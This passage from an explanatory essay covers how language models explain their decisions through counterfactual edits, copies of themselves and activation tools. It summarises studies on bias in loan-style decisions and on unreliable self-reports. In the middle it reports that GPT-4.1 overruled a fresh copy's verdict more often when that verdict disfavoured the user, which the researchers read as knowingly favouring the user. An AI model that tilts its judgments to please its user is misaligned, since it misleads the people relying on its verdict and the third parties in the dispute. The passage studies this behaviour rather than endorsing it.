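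Such guesses can go wrong even in simple arithmetic. In an example from *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), Llama 3.1 70B tried to rewrite a maths problem so that the answer would be 25. The correct answer to the new problem was 22, and the model answered 26 when given it as a fresh question.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared asking a model to imagine an edit to its input with actually making the edit. They asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen 2.5 7B to make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without information about race and gender. Including this information changed the difference between GPT-4.1's scores for "yes" and "no" by an average of 3.85, enough to change a probability of 50 per cent to 98 per cent. When they included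 the information but told GPT-4.1 to answer as it would have without knowing it, the difference was even further from its value when the information was left out, 9.24 away on average. For Qwen, the average distance rose from 1.34 to 5.46.

Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to answer as if it didn't know the person's race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool 35 per cent of the time. It never explicitly mentioned race or gender in the prompts it sent, but it sometimes revealed the person's gender with a pronoun. Qwen used the tool less often and removed the information less reliably.

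To see how the models would use a proper test, the researchers gave them the copy's answer to a correctly edited prompt. Both models usually followed that answer, and their decisions no longer showed a significant bias for or against any group. A model with this tool could answer the doctor by sending her message, without the suggestion, to a copy of itself and reporting the copy's answer.

A model may not accept the result of even a good experiment. In disputes between the user and someone else, GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict 83 per cent of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76 per cent when it didn't. Christian and Mazor interpret this as the model knowingly favouring the user. But the model might have given less weight to an unwelcome verdict without representing that it was doing so, as people often do. Either way, anyone can see that the model received the verdict and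 sometimes overruled it.

Researchers are also giving models tools for working with activations. *Retrieval is Enough* describes an agent that can search a database of recorded activations and remove chosen directions from them. An agent could use such tools to study its own recorded activations, but they would work just as well on another model's.

A model's unaided reports about such interventions are less dependable. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad altered the activations of three models and asked them about states resembling emotions. When the models were given example answers from the wrong source, their reports shifted towards those examples. Konrad recommends changing the examples while keeping the intervention the same, to check that the report still follows the intervention.

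### What an edit can and cannot show

An edit may change more than intended. If the doctor deletes "I suspect acid reflux", she removes her opinion but may also remove the only sign that the writer is a doctor. She could instead replace acid reflux with gallstones and see whether the diagnosis changes to match. In CHIVE, a judge model looked for edits that changed several things at once, and this check removed about a tenth of the claims.

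An edit can also miss a cause when another cause is enough to produce the same answer. Suppose the model would diagnose acid reflux if either the symptoms clearly pointed to it or the doctor suggested it. When both are present, deleting either one leaves the diagnosis unchanged, so testing them separately would make it seem that neither mattered. The doctor would have to remove both, then restore them one at a time. With many possible causes, there are too many combinations to test, and investigators can only test causes they have thought of.

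These experiments also provide little evidence about what happens inside the model. The agent wrote in its report on randomNum that the parameter names create an expectation that overrides Gemma's mathematical reasoning. The experiments support the claim that the names cause the error, but not that they do so by overriding this reasoning. Gemma might have computed the right range and then discarded it, or it might never have combined the steps. To find out, researchers would have to trace or alter its activations.

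Finally, an outsider can run the same experiment and get the same result, so a model that explains itself this way doesn't meet Li's definition of introspection, which requires an advantage over other explainers. The model is using evidence from outward behaviour, even if that behaviour comes from a copy of itself.

This is an advantage for the doctor. She has no direct way to check a model's claim that it noticed her suggestion affecting its diagnosis. But if the model reports that reflux diagnoses fell from 24 in 30 to 9 in 30 when it deleted her suggestion, she can repeat the test with 60 short replies. She can also keep both versions of her message and rerun them whenever the developers update the model.
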